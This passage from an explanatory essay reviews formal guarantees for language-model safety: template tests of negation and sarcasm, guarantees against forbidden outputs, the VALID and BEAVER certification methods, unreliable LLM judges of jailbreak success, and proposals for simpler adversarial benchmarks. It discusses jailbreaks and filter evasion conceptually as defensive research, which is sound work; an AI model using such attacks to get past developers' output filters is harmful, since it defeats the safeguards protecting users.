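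| BERT, ordinary | 79.3% | 69.7% | about 84.5% |

The small networks scored high on ordinary sentences, but on the three tasks they did little better than guessing, and often worse. Bound training did not reliably help. It made the fully connected network worse at all three tasks but raised a convolutional network's accuracy on negation from 37.5% to 49.5%, which is still no better than guessing. A network can therefore become more robust to small changes in its word vectors without learning to handle negation.

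Adding human-collected examples of each phenomenon to the training data helped the LSTM and self-attention networks in some cases, but only when the researchers weighted the examples heavily. A factor of 500 had no effect, 750 produced the gains in the table, and 1,000 removed them. BERT did much better than either network, even without added examples. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that pre-training on large amounts of text explains this, because a very deep LSTM matched BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences but scored only 57.9% on negation in a separate set of human-collected examples, where BERT scored 85.5%.

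These results depend on the templates. BERT scored about 84.5% on templated sarcasm but only 71.1% on the human-collected examples, so the templates may be too easy. Some of their labels are also doubtful. One template labels "This thriller movie is not extremely bad" as positive, although many readers would take it as faint praise at best. A model that answers "negative" is marked wrong even though that reading is defensible.

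Because the definition concerns an average, a model can meet it while failing on some texts. A developer could get a stronger guarantee by checking every sentence the same templates can produce. A template with ten genres, five intensifiers and twenty adjectives produces 1,000 sentences, which a computer can check in seconds. If all the answers are correct, the check proves that the model gives the intended answer to every one of these sentences, including those where the answer should change. The proof wouldn't cover sentences the templates can't produce. To cover more texts, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suggest having a language model write new ones and people reject the bad ones, which would again require a panel of judges.

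### Outputs that must never appear

Some requirements don't compare two inputs at all. A developer may want a model never to reveal a password, whatever anyone asks it. If F is the set of forbidden outputs, the requirement is

for every input x, f(x) is not in F.

Jailbreaks are inputs that make a language model produce content its developers tried to block. Rando and colleagues explain that the developer wants to prevent this output regardless of the input, so no neighbourhood is needed. An attack on an image classifier, by contrast, is only interesting if the altered picture still shows the original object, so researchers needed something like a norm ball. For jailbreaks, Premise 2 no longer applies, and neither does the worry that an attacker will find a rewording outside the certified set.

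The judge now has to decide whether an output belongs to F. If a program can do this, the guarantee is easy to get. Suppose a model fills in two numbers on a medicine label, the tablets per dose n and the hours between doses h. A short program can block the label unless the daily dose, 24n/h, is at most 2 tablets. Every label that leaves the system then states a dose within the limit. The proof depends only on the program, so it holds for any prompt and any model, even an untrustworthy one.

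This guarantee covers safety but not usefulness, since a system that blocks every label also satisfies it. It also depends on the two number fields. If the model may write free text, the program has to interpret the output's meaning, for example to recognise that "one every eight hours" exceeds the limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to check. They prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that filtering can be computationally intractable when harm is not easy to check.

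Between these extremes, a developer may be able to limit the probability of each forbidden output. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) does this for chatbots that should stay on one subject. Its system, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about that subject. For a prompt x, VALID works as follows.

1. L proposes a response y with N tokens.
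2. The system accepts y if L(y|x), the probability that L gives to y, is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), the probability that the guide gives to it.
3. Otherwise L tries again, and after T failures the system declines to answer.

Each attempt can produce y with probability at most L(y|x), and only if y passes the test. After at most T attempts, the probability that the whole system produces y is therefore at most

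T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so this limit is the same for every prompt an attacker could write. For example, suppose y has 20 tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic response a probability of 1/64, the limit is 2^40 × 2^−120 = 2^−80, or about 10^−24. If it gives each token of an on-topic response a probability of 1/4, the limit is 1, which restricts nothing.

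Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had a limit below 10^−10. Stricter limits lower accuracy. On a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. Requiring a limit of 10^−5 for every off-topic text in the test set reduced this to 66.7%, and requiring 10^−10 reduced it to 47.7%.

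These limits apply to individual responses, but a developer usually cares about the chance of getting any forbidden response. If there were 10^12 forbidden responses, each with a limit of 10^−10, the limits would add up to 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list the whole forbidden set, so they check a finite sample. They also expect that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID could keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax but probably couldn't stop it from recommending the wrong dose.

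*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes upper and lower limits on the total probability of acceptable responses, but for one prompt at a time. It follows the model's possible responses token by token, starting with the most likely, and has a fixed judge check each finished response. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55, the unacceptable ones 0.15, and the unexplored ones 0.30. The true probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.55 and 0.85, and exploring further can only narrow this range.

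The method works with any judge that always gives the same verdict on the same response, but the meaning of its guarantees depends on the judge. In one test, the judge looked for any of 3,294 email addresses from a corporate archive. Matching text is enough to decide whether a response contains a listed address, so the guarantee can be taken literally. In another test, the judge was Detoxify, a learned classifier of toxic language. The program certified that Llama-3.3-70B had more than a 10% chance of a toxic continuation on 279 of 300 prompts, compared with 54 for Qwen3-4B, but "toxic" means whatever Detoxify scores at 0.5 or higher. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the chosen judge, like the certificates for rewordings. The tests covered responses of at most 32 tokens because the number of possible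 continuations grows quickly with length.

Researchers usually use a language model to judge outputs that no simple program can assess. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels on responses that models gave under attack. In the tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Averaging their scores did not solve this, because sometimes almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for responses that judges had wrongly called harmful.

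The sample makes these judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. But a safety guarantee depends on the flagged responses. A certificate proving that a model's outputs always satisfy one of these judges could be correct and still provide little evidence about whether the outputs were harmful.

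### Simple objectives and real threats

One response is to study only what researchers can measure reliably. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacks against language models mixes the question of what a model ought to do with the question of whether an attacker can make it do something else. People disagree about the first question, so a test of "harmfulness" gives different results with different judges. The paper proposes narrower tests. One could check whether a model uses slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. In another, developers would train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. Researchers would know in advance that some input releases the key, and anyone could see whether an attack had succeeded.

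Rando and colleagues also favor formal, well-defined sub-problems when the aim is scientific understanding. They argue that researchers who can't make progress on carefully limited problems are unlikely to make progress on vaguer ones. But they don't want all research to take this form, because they think showing that someone can manipulate a deployed model is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. They ask authors to state which of the two aims a paper serves.

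The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that simple tests may stop reflecting real threats. A deployed system has filters, monitoring and other components around the model, and a test of the model alone can miss weaknesses in how they work together. Progress on the test may create a false sense of security. Image classifier defences that did well inside norm balls, for example, could still fail after a change of colour or weather. In language models, people have found serious weaknesses that automated tests missed.

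If developers treat a test for slurs as a test of harmlessness, they could repeat the mistake made with the norm ball, which was only ever a necessary condition. The slur test would still be useful for comparing attacks and defences, which is what Schwinn and colleagues mainly want it for.

The risk of drift is much smaller when the measurable property is what the developer wants. A hospital that must not print a daily dose above two tablets can check the two numbers on the label, which directly tests the requirement. A bank that wants its chatbot never to reveal a password can block the exact string, but a description of the password in other words would still pass, so the check covers slightly less than the bank wants.
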